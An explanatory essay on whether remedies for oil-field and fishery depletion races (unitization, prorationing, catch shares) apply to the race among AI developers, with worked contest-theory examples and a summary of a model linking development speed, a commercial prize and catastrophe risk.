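# Depletion races and winner-take-all races: do remedies for oil and fish apply to AI?

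## Oil and fish races, patent races and arms races

In a depletion race, each party hurries to take units from a common-pool resource before others do. A common-pool resource, such as an oil field or a fishery, is a stock that many can draw on, and each user's take leaves less for the rest. In a prize race, the parties compete for a reward that goes mainly to whoever arrives first. In the strict case, called winner-take-all, the others get nothing. Competition for a patent is the usual example. Arms races between states resemble prize races in some ways, but no judge declares a winner, and each state measures itself only against the others.

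Depletion races and winner-take-all races both waste effort. Economists call this waste rent dissipation, the loss of a resource's or prize's net value to the effort of competing for it. In American oil fields and a number of fisheries, governments and producers stopped much of it by setting binding limits on the total take, dividing the stock into agreed shares, or both. The companies and states developing artificial intelligence (AI) are also racing one another. Whether the remedies for oil and fish could slow them depends on what they are racing for.

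### The rule of capture

In the United States, the owner of a piece of land usually owns the minerals under it and leases an oil company the right to extract them. One reservoir can lie under many tracts. Under the rule of capture, the oil and gas belong to whoever extracts them. In *Contracting for the utilization of oil fields*, Libecap (1990) compares this to fish and wildlife, which also become someone's property only when that person takes them.

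The rule does harm mainly because oil, unlike solid minerals, moves underground, as the magazine Resources points out in its account of the oil rush. A well creates a zone of low pressure, and oil flows towards it, including oil from under the neighbour's land. A company that waits therefore loses oil to one that does not.

The hurry also damages the reservoir. Oil typically lies between natural gas above and water below, with more gas dissolved in the oil, and the pressure pushes the oil up a well without pumping. When companies extract too fast, the pressure drops and the dissolved gas comes out of the oil. Gas is lighter and reaches the wells first, so each barrel of oil extracted lowers the pressure more than the last. The remaining oil thickens, some of it stays in the rock permanently, and companies have to pump the rest at much higher cost. *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure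 on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) gives the example of the Kelly-Snyder field in Texas, where pressure fell by 46 percent between 1947 and 1952, from 3,122 to 1,675 pounds per square inch.

Every company on a field can know all this and still drill, because a company keeps all the oil from a well it adds, while the loss of pressure falls on everyone. An earlier article, *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins 1984), works out how this incentive varies with a company's share of the field's output. A company that produces nearly all the oil has good reason to slow down because it also bears nearly all the added cost, but a company with a tiny share bears almost none of it and goes on producing until the price only just covers what it spends on extraction. Landowners made matters worse by writing short leases that expired unless the company produced quickly.

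The Hendrick field in west Texas shows how expensive a race for oil could become. From its discovery in June 1927 until May 1928, companies drilled there with almost no restriction. They sank one well for every 10 acres, at $57,000 a well, although one for every 80 acres would have drained the porous rock rapidly. They therefore spent $456,000 on every 80 acres instead of $57,000. Pressure fell so far that they had to begin pumping early. They also built tanks, because neighbours couldn't drain oil in a tank. In the first five months of 1928, storage on the field rose from about 5.3 million barrels to 11 million, at a cost of $3.8 million.

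Within two months of the discovery of the neighbouring Yates field, its operators had agreed to restrict production. They stored only 783,000 barrels there, at a cost of $274,000, although Yates was the larger field. Wells on Yates were also much cheaper, at about $15,000 each, which ought to have encouraged more drilling. Libecap and Wiggins attribute the difference to the number of companies that had to agree. Only six had completed wells on Yates when the agreement was made, and one owned 71 percent of the wells.

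### How unitization changes the incentive

The operators on Yates still produced separately, each under a quota. Unitization goes further and runs an oil field as one operation. The owners hand their production rights to a single company, the unit operator, which decides where to drill and how fast to produce. The owners then divide the net revenue by a formula agreed in advance, rather than by what each pumps.

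A simple example with invented figures shows how this changes the decision to drill. Suppose ten companies hold equal parts of a field, and one is considering a well that costs $57,000. The well would produce $100,000 worth of oil, but $90,000 worth of that would otherwise have come up through the neighbours' wells. Under the rule of capture, the company keeps all the oil and gains $43,000, while the field as a whole gains only $10,000 worth of oil and so loses $47,000. If the ten companies instead form a unit in which each receives a tenth of the revenue and pays a tenth of the costs, the same well would lose the company $4,700. No company would then have a reason to drill it, because each earns the most when the field as a whole does.

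In 1945 Oklahoma passed a law that let its regulator, the Oklahoma Corporation Commission, force unwilling owners into a unit once a large majority had agreed. The commission used the law almost at once on the West Cement Medrano field. Opponents tried and failed to repeal it in 1947. Libecap and Wiggins report that by 1951 the unit was producing 70,000 barrels a day more than the field would have yielded without it, worth about $180,000 a day. The operator achieved this without new technology, by plugging the wells that brought up too much gas, producing from those that brought up little, and returning the gas to the reservoir instead of selling it. The figure comes from the commission's own files and rests on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, so it is less certain than a measured change, but the physics of the reservoir would lead one to expect a gain.

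Despite gains of this size, owners had completely unitized only 12 of the country's roughly 3,000 oil fields by 1947, Libecap and Wiggins report. Negotiations usually broke down over the shares. Owners have to fix these permanently, because after a unit starts work nobody can tell which lease a given barrel would have come from. Each company knows its own part of the reservoir best, and other companies have little reason to trust what it tells them. On the Prentice field in west Texas, the companies' estimates of how porous the rock was differed by 60 to 100 percent, which helped to delay agreement for nine years. Small companies with unusually productive leases had the strongest reason to hold out, since they expected any formula to undervalue those leases.

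Timing mattered a great deal. On federal land, companies typically formed a unit before anyone had found oil. Nobody yet knew who held the best part of the field, so the companies could agree to share by acreage. In Oklahoma and Texas, the law allowed units only on developed fields, by which time everyone knew, or thought they knew, what they stood to lose. The table shows the share of each state's oil that came from fully unitized fields, based on data that Libecap and Wiggins collected.

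| State | When owners bargained | Consent needed | 1948 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (largely federal land) | Usually before discovery | A majority | 58% | 82% |
| Oklahoma | After development | 85% from 1945, 63% from 1951 | 9% | 38% |
| Texas | After development | Everyone | 0% | 20% |

The states' fields also differed in size and age, which affect how easily owners agree. After adjusting for both, Libecap and Wiggins estimated that the federal rules raised Wyoming's unitized share in 1975 by 59 percentage points over what Texas's rules would have produced. On older federal fields, where companies had drilled before they bargained, negotiations were long and failed much as they did in Texas, so early bargaining seems to explain more of the gap than federal ownership does.

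Where owners could not agree on a unit, state regulators fell back on prorationing, capping a field's output and giving each producer a quota. This kept producers on the field and required no agreement about what each lease was worth. But producers could still race to increase their shares of the capped output, because regulators often set quotas by the well to win over small companies, and a company could raise its quota by drilling. On the East Texas field, the Texas Railroad Commission, which regulated oil in that state, allowed 225 barrels a day per well in September 1931. Over the following year and a half, companies drilled an average of 110 wells a week. To hold total output steady, the commission had to keep cutting the allowance, which was down to 37 barrels by December 1932. A congressional committee later reported that the quota rules had contributed to the drilling of 23,000 unnecessary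 wells at $26,000 each, or about $600 million.

### The race to fish and catch shares

Fishery managers ran into a similar difficulty. They usually protected a stock by setting a limit on the total catch, counting the landings, and closing the season when the fleet reached the limit. This leaves fish for next year, but it does not cap any one boat's catch, so each crew tries to fill its hold before the others use up the limit. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, in *Slowing the race to fish*, observe that an industry-wide catch limit leaves the incentive to race in place and can even strengthen it. Owners buy bigger boats and more powerful engines, the fleet reaches the limit sooner, and the season gets shorter, which makes speed even more valuable the following year.

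By the early 1990s, the Alaska halibut fishery had reached an extreme form of this. In the last years of the old system, the season lasted only a few days, during which the commercial fleet landed its whole limit of about 43 million pounds, according to *United States Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fixed Gear Individual Fishing Quota Program* by the Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigns for catch shares. Boats crowded the same grounds and lost gear to one another. Managers could not count landings fast enough, and the fleet sometimes exceeded the limit. Processors received the year's fish all at once and had to freeze most of it, which lowered the price. CFEC, an Alaska state agency, reported that the short openings were sometimes dangerous, particularly for small boats in bad weather.

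A catch share is a right to a fixed fraction of a fishery's total permitted catch. Alaska introduced catch shares for halibut in 1995, called individual fishing quotas. Managers gave each qualifying participant a percentage of an area's quota, based on their recent fishing history. Every year managers set the area's total limit and convert the percentages into pounds. Someone who holds 0.1% of an area's quota may catch 10,000 pounds when the limit is 10 million pounds, and 12,000 pounds when it is 12 million.

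Speed then loses most of its value. A boat that stays in harbour in March can still catch its 10,000 pounds in October, because no other boat may take them. A faster engine makes the trip more expensive without raising the permitted catch, and the owner can wait for good weather or a better price. Holders also gain an interest in the health of the stock, since a larger stock allows a higher limit, which gives every share more pounds. All this depends on the managers enforcing each boat's quota, because boats that could exceed their quotas without penalty would again have a reason to hurry.

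After 1995 the halibut season grew from a few days to more than eight months. Szymkowiak, Marrinan and Kasperski reviewed the quota programme's first twenty years in *The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota*. They found that between the start of the programme and 2014, the number of active halibut vessels fell by 73 percent and the number of quota holders by 44 percent. Fewer boats meant less wasted capital but also fewer crew jobs, and young people who wanted to enter the fishery now had to buy quota from those who had received it at the start. The managers had foreseen some of this and capped how much quota one holder could own and how much one vessel could catch. Szymkowiak and colleagues do not claim that the quotas caused every change. Total catch limits also fell, especially in the later years, and that alone may have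 led holders to pool their quota on fewer boats.

In *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) tested whether catch shares slow the race in general, and not only where it is unusually bad, by studying 39 American fisheries that had adopted them. They matched each fishery with a similar one that had not adopted catch shares at the time, and compared how the timing of the harvest changed in the two. Without this comparison, longer seasons caused by fuel prices, weather or demand could be mistaken for an effect of the policy. On average, seasons became longer under catch shares. Birkenbach, in *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"*, estimates that fisheries took about one month longer to land 80 percent of their catch.

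That is a much smaller change than Alaska's, and the average hides some fisheries whose seasons barely changed and a few whose seasons got shorter. The exceptions tended to be cheaper species that boats catch alongside more valuable ones. Birkenbach (2018), in *More Value From the Same Fish*, reports that New England's cod season, for example, lengthened while its haddock season got shorter. A crew with quota for several species may catch one quickly to spend more time on another, which has little to do with fear that a rival will get the fish. The gains in price are less certain than the gains in time. Birkenbach, Kaczan and colleagues studied the same 39 fisheries in *Do Catch Shares Increase Prices?* and found that prices rose for some species and fell for others.

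A few fisheries have tried something closer to unitization. *Unitization of spatially connected renewable resources* (Kaffine and Costello, 2010) describes a short-lived cooperative in the salmon fishery at Chignik, Alaska, in which about a fifth of the licence holders fished and the rest stayed ashore. Members who fished received $63,000 each, and those who did not received $23,000. In the paper's model, several owners each control one patch of sea, and fish drift between the patches. When participation is compulsory, the owners harvest at the best rate for the whole fishery only if they pool all their profits, because an owner who keeps part of the profit from his own patch still gains by catching fish that would have drifted to another patch.

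### Patent races and arms races

These remedies were hard to negotiate, but oil revenue and fish can at least be split into portions of any size, and a small portion is still worth having. The economist Dean Lueck makes a related distinction between taking first possession of a whole stock and possessing only the units one takes from it. Under the rule of capture, a driller owns only the barrels he brings up, whereas a patent gives its holder rights to the whole invention.

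A patent is an exclusive right to make, use and sell an invention for a limited time, usually twenty years from the application. In a patent race, several inventors or companies work on the same problem, and the first to succeed gets that right. In most countries today, that means the first to file an application, even if someone else had the idea earlier. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and for Elisha Gray both took papers on the telephone to the United States patent office, and Bell got the patent.

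A patent race does not deplete a stock. One laboratory's work reduces the others' chance of getting the invention first, but does not make the invention less valuable. The waste comes from duplicated research and haste. If ten companies each spend $10 million pursuing a patent worth $100 million, together they spend as much as the patent is worth, and nine of them get nothing. By contrast, a fishing boat that reaches the grounds second usually still catches some fish. Patent races are still prize races, but in practice they are often not strictly winner-take-all, because a losing company may find a way around the patent or use what it learned on another product.

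In an arms race, states build up military forces against each other, and what matters is their relative strength. In 1889, Britain adopted a policy of keeping its navy at least as strong as the next two largest navies combined. Under such a standard, a fleet can become too small without losing any ships if other navies grow. If two rivals with ten battleships each build ten more, both have paid for the ships but neither is stronger relative to the other.

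Losing an arms race can also be worse than losing a patent race. A company that loses a patent race loses its research money and perhaps a market it hoped to enter, but a state that falls far behind in an arms race can lose territory or independence it already had. This gives a state reason to keep building even if it doesn't want to dominate anyone. It may also encourage preemption, which is acting early because a rival would otherwise act first. An arms race also has no equivalent of a patent office to end it, so a state that is behind can try to catch up for as long as it can pay.

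### Decisive strategic advantage

Some writers on AI think that rivals might no longer be able to catch up. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Most technical leads are much smaller. A company may have the best product for a year or two, or a state may have better aircraft, but their rivals survive and respond.

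People who expect advanced AI to be different mostly point to its possible use in AI research. If AI systems could improve AI systems, a developer with a small lead might use them to widen it, and could then apply the improved systems to weapons, computer attacks and industry before anyone else caught up. Others doubt that any developer could keep such a lead for long. The disagreement matters for policy because a race for a lasting lead has a single winner, like a patent race, and endangers the losers, like an arms race.

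The remedies for oil and fish are harder to apply to a race for dominance. Owners could accept shares instead of racing because a tenth of an oil field's revenue, or even a thousandth of the halibut catch, is worth having. Dominance can't be shared among rivals in this way, since ten developers with equal power would have no dominance over each other. If AI developers are racing for that kind of lead, it is unclear what an agreement between them would divide.

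## A worked comparison of a depletion race and a prize race

The first person to take possession of something unowned usually becomes its owner. Lueck (1995), in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law*, argues that this rule can cause waste in two ways. People race to claim a stock if the first possessor gets all of it, and they take too much from it if they own only the units they take.

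*Property Rights and Property Law* (Lueck and Miceli, 2004) uses bison to compare the two races. A law could give a hunter each animal he kills, or it could give the whole living herd to whoever claims it first. In practice hunters owned what they killed, because guarding a claim to a living herd cost too much. Hunters who own only their kills shrink the herd. People racing to claim the whole herd would leave it unharmed, but they would spend too much before anyone owned it.

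Lueck predicts a different legal response to each kind of race. When people would race for a whole stock, the law tends to assign ownership early, while the claimants still differ a good deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that claiming a piece of land would cost one settler $500 and everyone else $900. The settler can wait until just before the land is worth $900, when the others would claim it, and keep the $400 difference. If it cost everyone $500, competition would leave the winner with no gain. Rivals usually learn to copy the leader's methods, so these differences shrink over time and a later race wastes more. When people can own only what they take, Lueck expects the law to limit access and restrict the sale of access rights.

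Sperm whales fought back, and a chase could be long. Nineteenth-century whalers gave the whale to the crew whose harpoon struck it first, as long as that crew kept up the pursuit. Settling ownership early was useful because it left other boats with less reason to join the chase.

Assigning rights early can also give them to someone who cannot make use of them, while assigning them late makes the contest longer and more expensive. Oliar and Stern (2019) describe this trade-off in *Right on Time*, and their example of an early award is George Selden's patent on the automobile. Selden got the patent first, but Henry Ford turned out to be much better at making cars. Allen (2020), in *Right on Time: Not Quite Right on Economics*, replies that such a mistake matters little when rights are cheap to trade, since Ford could have bought the patent. Trading was evidently not that cheap, because the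 dispute went to court. The court held that Ford had not infringed.

This argument for acting early differs from the one for oil. On federal land in Wyoming, companies could agree on shares because nobody knew who held the best part of the field. Lueck's argument works best when one claimant is clearly ahead, so the two arguments could support different times for an agreement on AI.

### What it costs to claim something too soon

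In *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, Haddock works through an example of how much a race for a whole stock can waste. Farmers in the east are considering an empty plot in the west. The labour and equipment needed to farm it earn 200 a year in the east. In the west, their earnings would rise by 10 each year, reaching 200 in a certain year. The plot should therefore stay empty until that year.

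But whoever settles it gets all the later gains, so someone will accept a loss of 10 to arrive a year early. Someone else will then accept a loss of 20 the year before that, and so on. If farmers discount future income at 10 percent a year, one of them will settle the plot ten years early, when it earns only 100. His losses over those ten years cancel out everything he gains afterwards, so the race uses up the plot's entire net value without damaging the land.

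Haddock prefers an auction. If the government owns the plot and sells it, bidders will pay roughly what the future gains are worth, and the buyer has no reason to settle it early. But the seller must be able to describe what is being sold. An invention that no one has yet imagined can't be auctioned, just as the radio spectrum couldn't have been auctioned in the 1700s. For inventions, he accepts a race but wants the reward limited, as it is when a patent expires, because a smaller reward justifies less hurry. The patent still has to last for some time, or there would be no reason to do the research.

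An auction also requires a seller who can enforce the buyer's title. There may be no such seller between states, and Haddock points out that governments may then compete to seize the title themselves.

He also argues, against the legal scholar Richard Epstein, that fish and oil are not a special case. Overfishing damages the stock, while settling a farm early does no similar damage, but in both cases people spend money to get ahead of one another, so one formula can describe both races.

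### One formula for both races

Suppose each player chooses an amount of effort, such as boats, wells or research spending. Write xᵢ for player i's effort and X for everyone's effort together. Player i's payoff is then:

(xᵢ / X) · F(X) − c · xᵢ

F(X) is the total value the players obtain together, and c is the cost of one unit of effort. The fraction xᵢ/X is player i's share of the total effort. In a fishery, it is also the player's share of the catch, as in Lueck and Miceli's model of a resource open to everyone. In a prize race, it is the player's probability of winning the whole prize.

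In a depletion race, F depends on total effort. Adding boats increases the total catch up to a point, then reduces it. In a prize race, F is a constant, V, the value of the prize. Economists call this version a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, and *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) describes it as probably the most popular model of a winner-take-all contest. *Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) uses a general formula of this kind to cover shared resources, competition between companies, research, and rent-seeking, which is spending to obtain a favour such as a monopoly licence.

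A patent race can be equivalent to a Tullock contest, even though the inventors compete for speed and nobody draws lots. Suppose each laboratory makes one investment at the start, and its chance of making the discovery at any moment is proportional to that investment. A laboratory that invests three times as much as its only rival is then three times as likely to be first, so it has a 75 percent chance of getting the patent. If neither laboratory minds waiting, its expected payoff is its chance of winning times the value of the patent, minus its investment, the same as in a Tullock contest.

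Hinnosaar credits the first proof of this to Baye and Hoppe (2003), *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*. Two games are strategically equivalent when the same choices give the players the same payoffs, apart from differences that don't affect which choices are best. Results about lobbyists competing for a licence therefore also apply to laboratories competing for a patent. The equivalence is exact only if the laboratories don't discount the future. If they do, more investment makes the invention worth more today by bringing it sooner, so F rises with total effort and some of the hurry is useful.

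### Two fishing boats

Two boats each choose how much effort to put into fishing, at a cost of 1 per unit. Each unit brings in fish worth 19 − X, where X is the boats' total effort, so each unit brings in less as X grows. A boat that puts in effort xᵢ has a payoff of xᵢ(18 − X) after costs.

If one boat puts in 6 units of effort and the other puts in x, the other earns x(12 − x), which is highest when x is also 6. When both put in 6, neither can gain by changing only its own effort, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. Total effort is 12, and each boat earns 6 × 6 = 36.

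The two would earn most together with a total effort of 9. If each accepts a quota of 4.5 units, it earns 4.5 × 9 = 40.5. They also land more fish, worth 90 in total instead of 84, because the extra effort in the race reduced the catch.

Now suppose one boat keeps to its quota and the other cheats. The cheat does best with 6.75 units and earns about 45.6, which is 12.5 percent more than if both had complied. The boat that complied earns about 30, which is a quarter less than if both had complied and somewhat less than the 36 it would have earned in a race, but still a reasonable income.

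### Two laboratories

In the prize race, two laboratories compete for a prize of 100, and effort again costs 1 per unit. In equilibrium each spends 25. Each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50, so its expected payoff is 25. If only one laboratory raised its spending to 35, its chance of winning would rise to 58 percent, but its expected payoff would fall to about 23.

Together they spend half the value of the prize to decide who gets it. If they agreed to spend 1 each, both would still have an even chance, and each would expect to net 49. This is a much bigger improvement than the boats could achieve, because the boats need effort to catch fish, whereas effort in the prize race only changes who wins.

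Cheating is also much more profitable. Against a rival that spends 1, a laboratory does best by spending 9. This gives it a 90 percent chance of winning and an expected payoff of 81, which is 65 percent more than it would get by complying. The other laboratory's expected payoff falls from 49 to 9, far below the 25 it would expect in an open race. The cheating laboratory spends much less than the 25 that each spends in an open race, so the violation may be hard to notice.

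Some of the contrast with the boats comes from how tight the limit is. If the laboratories agree to spend 16 each instead of 1, each expects 34. A laboratory that cheats as profitably as it can then expects only 36, and the other expects 24. A loose limit is therefore fairly easy to keep in a prize race, but it saves little. The lowest limit is the most valuable, but under it a small amount of hidden effort is enough to win most of the prize. The boats face less of this problem because they would catch fewer fish if they cut their effort far below 4.5.

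More players make both races more wasteful. Two boats that race earn 89 percent of the most they could earn together, and ten earn about 33 percent. After their spending, two laboratories have a combined gain of half the prize's value, and ten have a combined gain of a tenth.

The formula also explains why catch limits alone did little to slow the Alaska halibut fleet. Once managers fix the total catch, F is a constant and extra effort only changes who gets the fish. The fishery then has the same payoffs as a prize race, except that each boat gets a share of the catch instead of a chance at all of it. Catch shares replaced xᵢ/X with a fixed fraction, so a faster boat could no longer land more. Gardner, Moore and Walker (1997), writing about groundwater, note that economists widely expect individual quotas to reduce or remove the incentive to race. A fixed fraction would have the same effect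 on two laboratories if they could divide the prize, or its value, after one of them won.

### A prize that effort can destroy

A race can also have one winner and a resource that the players deplete. Suppose the laboratories' prize survives with probability exp(−0.02X), where exp is the exponential function and X is total effort. The prize is certain to survive if neither laboratory makes any effort, and each unit of effort by either one lowers the probability by about 2 percent of its current level. If the prize is destroyed, both laboratories get nothing and lose what they spent. F(X) is now 100 · exp(−0.02X).

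If the laboratories went on spending 25 each, the prize would survive only 37 percent of the time and both would expect to lose money. They therefore slow down to a new equilibrium, in which each spends about 10 and the prize survives about 67 percent of the time.

The danger has cut the laboratories' spending by more than half, but they still accept a one-in-three chance of destroying the prize they both want. Each laboratory gets the whole benefit of improving its own chance of winning, while its rival bears half the expected loss from the added risk. The oil companies had a similar incentive to drill when their neighbours bore part of the loss of pressure.

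If each unit of effort lowered the probability of survival by about 5 percent instead of 2, each laboratory would cut its spending further, to about 5.8. That cut would not be enough to offset the greater danger, and the prize would survive only 56 percent of the time. These figures are invented, and models of AI races replace them with explicit assumptions about safety.

The table compares the three examples. The agreed limit for the boats maximizes their joint payoff, while the limit of 1 for the laboratories is simply a very low one.

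| | Fishing boats | Fixed prize | Prize that effort can destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort of each in the race | 6 | 25 | 10 |
| Payoff of each in the race | 36 | 25 | 23.5 |
| Agreed limit for each | 4.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Payoff of each under the limit | 40.5 | 49 | 47 |
| Best effort for a cheat | 6.75 | 9 | 5 |
| Cheat's payoff | 45.6 | 81 | 69 |
| Payoff of the one that complied | 30.4 | 9 | 14 |

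Cheating is less attractive than it was with a fixed prize, because the cheater risks destroying the prize he hopes to win. He still gets nearly 50% more by cheating than by complying.

### What the examples leave out

Each example is played once, but fishing crews meet again every season. Lueck and Miceli note that people who expect a long relationship may hold back to protect it. A crew that cheats this year can lose its neighbours' cooperation next year. But if the prize is a permanent lead, the loser may have no later round in which to retaliate.

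Fish also reproduce, which a single-round example leaves out. Johnston (2005) argues in *The Rule of Capture and the Economic Dynamics of Natural Resource Use* that an unregulated fishery need not collapse. The fish can recover if boats leave quickly when catches are poor, relative to how fast the stock grows back.

The prize examples assume that a player's chance of winning is proportional to effort. Contests differ in how much they reward a small advantage, and *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) has a separate parameter for this. If the chance of winning the prize of 100 depended on the square of effort, two equal laboratories would spend 50 each and use up its whole value. If luck mattered more than it does in these examples, each would spend less than 25. The same paper points out that unsuccessful research can contribute to later inventions. In that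 case, a limit on effort would also reduce those contributions, which these examples ignore.

The players also choose their effort without seeing what the others have done. Hinnosaar finds that this makes no difference to total effort in a Tullock contest between two equal players. With more than two, total effort rises when later players can see earlier players' effort, because early players then have a reason to try harder to discourage later ones. Five players moving one after another exert more total effort than 24 moving at the same time. Publishing each developer's spending could therefore speed up a race that has no agreed limit, though parties to an agreement would need some of the same information to detect cheating.

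People often compete harder than the equilibrium predicts. *Over-dissipation and convergence in rent-seeking experiments* (2012) describes this as a robust result in contest experiments, where the participants' combined spending sometimes exceeds the value of the prize. The payoffs of 25 for racing laboratories may therefore be too high.

In these examples, a player who loses the prize loses only the effort he spent, but a state that loses an arms race may lose much more. If the loser in the fixed-prize example also lost 100, each side would spend 50 and expect to end up 50 worse off than without the contest. Neither could do better by dropping out, because it would then lose 100 for certain.

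## The view that AI developers are depleting a shared safety margin

People who compare AI to a fishery don't usually mean that AI itself could run out. One company's use of a published model leaves just as much for everyone else. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that taking from a stock of published models costs nothing, though adding to it remains expensive.

On this view, the shared stock is a safety margin, meaning the time left to learn how to control advanced AI before someone builds it, and the chance that everyone survives it. Each developer that speeds up leaves less of that time. Like the two laboratories whose effort could destroy their prize, the developer keeps the whole benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the added risk.

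Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants developers to slow down so that risk prevention "has time to keep up", and warns that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees about the incentives but doesn't want Amodei to set the pace, since Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. According to IFP, a policy institute, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

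Employees can ask a government to slow down their own AI company and keep working for it, just as a fishing crew can want a catch limit and still fish as hard as it can until there is one. But the employees' request doesn't show whether this is a depletion race or a winner-take-all race, because competitors for a single prize would also gain from a limit.

In a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) claims that AI development has the same structure as the overuse of a commons. Dasdan lists five conditions: there are several independent parties, their choices harm others, each gains by not holding back whatever the others do, all would be better off if everyone held back, and an agreement is hard to enforce. AI development plausibly meets these conditions. But Dasdan also finds them in arms races between states, and a patent race could meet them too, so they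 can't show whether AI developers are using up something they share.

### Why people ignore a danger they agree about

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) applies the argument to ethical guidelines for AI research. Organisations had published at least 84 guideline documents, and following them was generally voluntary. A researcher who follows a guideline may have to take extra precautions or refuse a lucrative military contract, while others benefit without making any sacrifice.

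In the model, each member of a group either gives something up to follow the guideline or ignores it. The group avoids the danger if enough members follow the guideline. Otherwise, there is some probability that everyone loses part of what they have, including those who followed the guideline.

As an invented example, suppose four researchers each start with 100 and give up 10 if they follow the guideline. If fewer than two follow it, each of the four has a 50 percent chance of losing 80, an expected loss of 40. A researcher who expects exactly one of the others to comply should comply too, because she gives up 10 to avoid an expected loss of 40. If she expects none of the others to comply, or at least two, she would give up 10 without changing the risk.

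In a large group, one person's choice rarely decides the outcome, so each person usually does better by ignoring the guideline. LaCroix and Mohseni simulated a population of 100 people in groups of up to 20, whose members tended to copy whoever was doing better. Cooperation spread more easily when it required less sacrifice, when groups were smaller, and when a group needed fewer cooperators. It also spread more easily when people thought failure would be more likely or more damaging. LaCroix and Mohseni therefore recommend modest, voluntary agreements among small groups, such as individual laboratories.

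The model explains why people who agree that a danger is real may still leave it to others to prevent it. But it has no stock that runs down, no choice of how fast to work, and no reward for finishing first. Each group in the model also succeeds or fails separately, whereas a catastrophe caused by one developer could harm everyone, so small agreements might leave the main danger in place. LaCroix and Mohseni themselves warn that conclusions from models of climate change, nuclear proliferation or water disputes may not transfer to AI.

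### Gan's model of the takeoff period

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models speed, a prize and a shared hazard together. The shared hazard is a risk of catastrophe that one developer's speed increases for all parties.

The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate the engineering work in machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power, or compute, among serving customers, research to make AI more capable, and safety research. Compute doubles every six months. Better AI also speeds up the research, so by the end of the period the same compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the start.

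At full speed, a developer puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety research, and the period lasts 18 months. The first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. A developer that halves its capability research finishes only about 4 months later, at about 22 months, because its compute keeps growing.

Part of the danger comes from using a powerful system, and it accumulates every month. The rest comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it at the full-speed rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A developer that slows down therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each stage, but is also exposed to the danger there for longer.

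Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as a cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), so the full-speed hazard of about 1.39 corresponds to 75 percent. The value of a month, V, is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers H. It equals H′(x)/τ(x), where x is the share of compute used for capability research. A small increase in x adds H′(x) to the hazard and saves τ(x) months, both per unit of x.

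At full speed, V is 8.3 percent a month, so another month of delay would lower H by about 0.083 and reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 73 percent.

The developers also compete for commercial leadership. Write Tₙ for the number of months developer n takes to finish the takeoff period. Its chance of winning the prize is:

exp(−κTₙ) / [exp(−κT₁) + exp(−κT₂) + … + exp(−κT_N)]

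N is the number of developers, and κ (kappa) measures how much arriving early matters. The prize is a lottery when κ is zero, and the first to arrive is almost certain to win when κ is very large. Gan's value of 0.075 is much closer to a lottery than to winner-take-all, since a year's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by only 2.5. A developer with a year's lead over two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

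If there is no catastrophe, every developer has a business worth B, and the winner also gets a prize worth Π. With N developers, the prize's share of the total value at stake is π = Π/(Π + NB). Gan assumes three developers and a prize worth three times B, so π is one half. A catastrophe at any developer destroys all three businesses and the prize. Developers discount future money at a rate r of 0.25 percent a month.

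### Three hurdles for one more month of delay

A developer slows down as long as the benefit of another month of delay outweighs the loss. In Gan's baseline, V falls as developers slow down, so at some point they stop slowing down. Gan calls V at that point a hurdle.

Under a common rule, all three developers move at the same pace and arrive together, so delay doesn't change anyone's chance of winning the prize. With each extra month of delay, they lose only the discount on later income. The best joint rule therefore slows them until V = r, or 0.25 percent a month.

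The model most resembles an oil field when each developer chooses its own pace but the prize is awarded by lottery. The condition then becomes V = Nr. One developer's speed endangers three equally valuable businesses, but it owns only one. It therefore counts a third of the damage, and accepts another month of delay only if the month is worth three times as much, or 0.75 percent.

When arriving early also improves the chance of winning, the condition is V = Nr + κ(N−1)π. Arriving a month before the others raises a developer's chance of winning from 33 percent to about 35 percent, which increases its expected payoff by about 2.5 percent. Because the developer still counts only a third of the damage, this adds three times as much, or 7.5 percent, to the hurdle, bringing it to about 8.3 percent.

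| | Condition | Hurdle per month | Compute in capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | V = r | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Separate choices, prize by lottery | V = Nr | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Race for the prize | V = Nr + κ(N−1)π | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

The common rule nearly stops capability research. If the rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the best common pace would use 7.7 percent of compute, and the probability of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

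### How much of the danger comes from the prize

Removing the contest lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, and a common rule then lowers it to 6 percent. Removing the contest therefore accounts for about 91 percent of the total reduction, or 63 of 69 percentage points.

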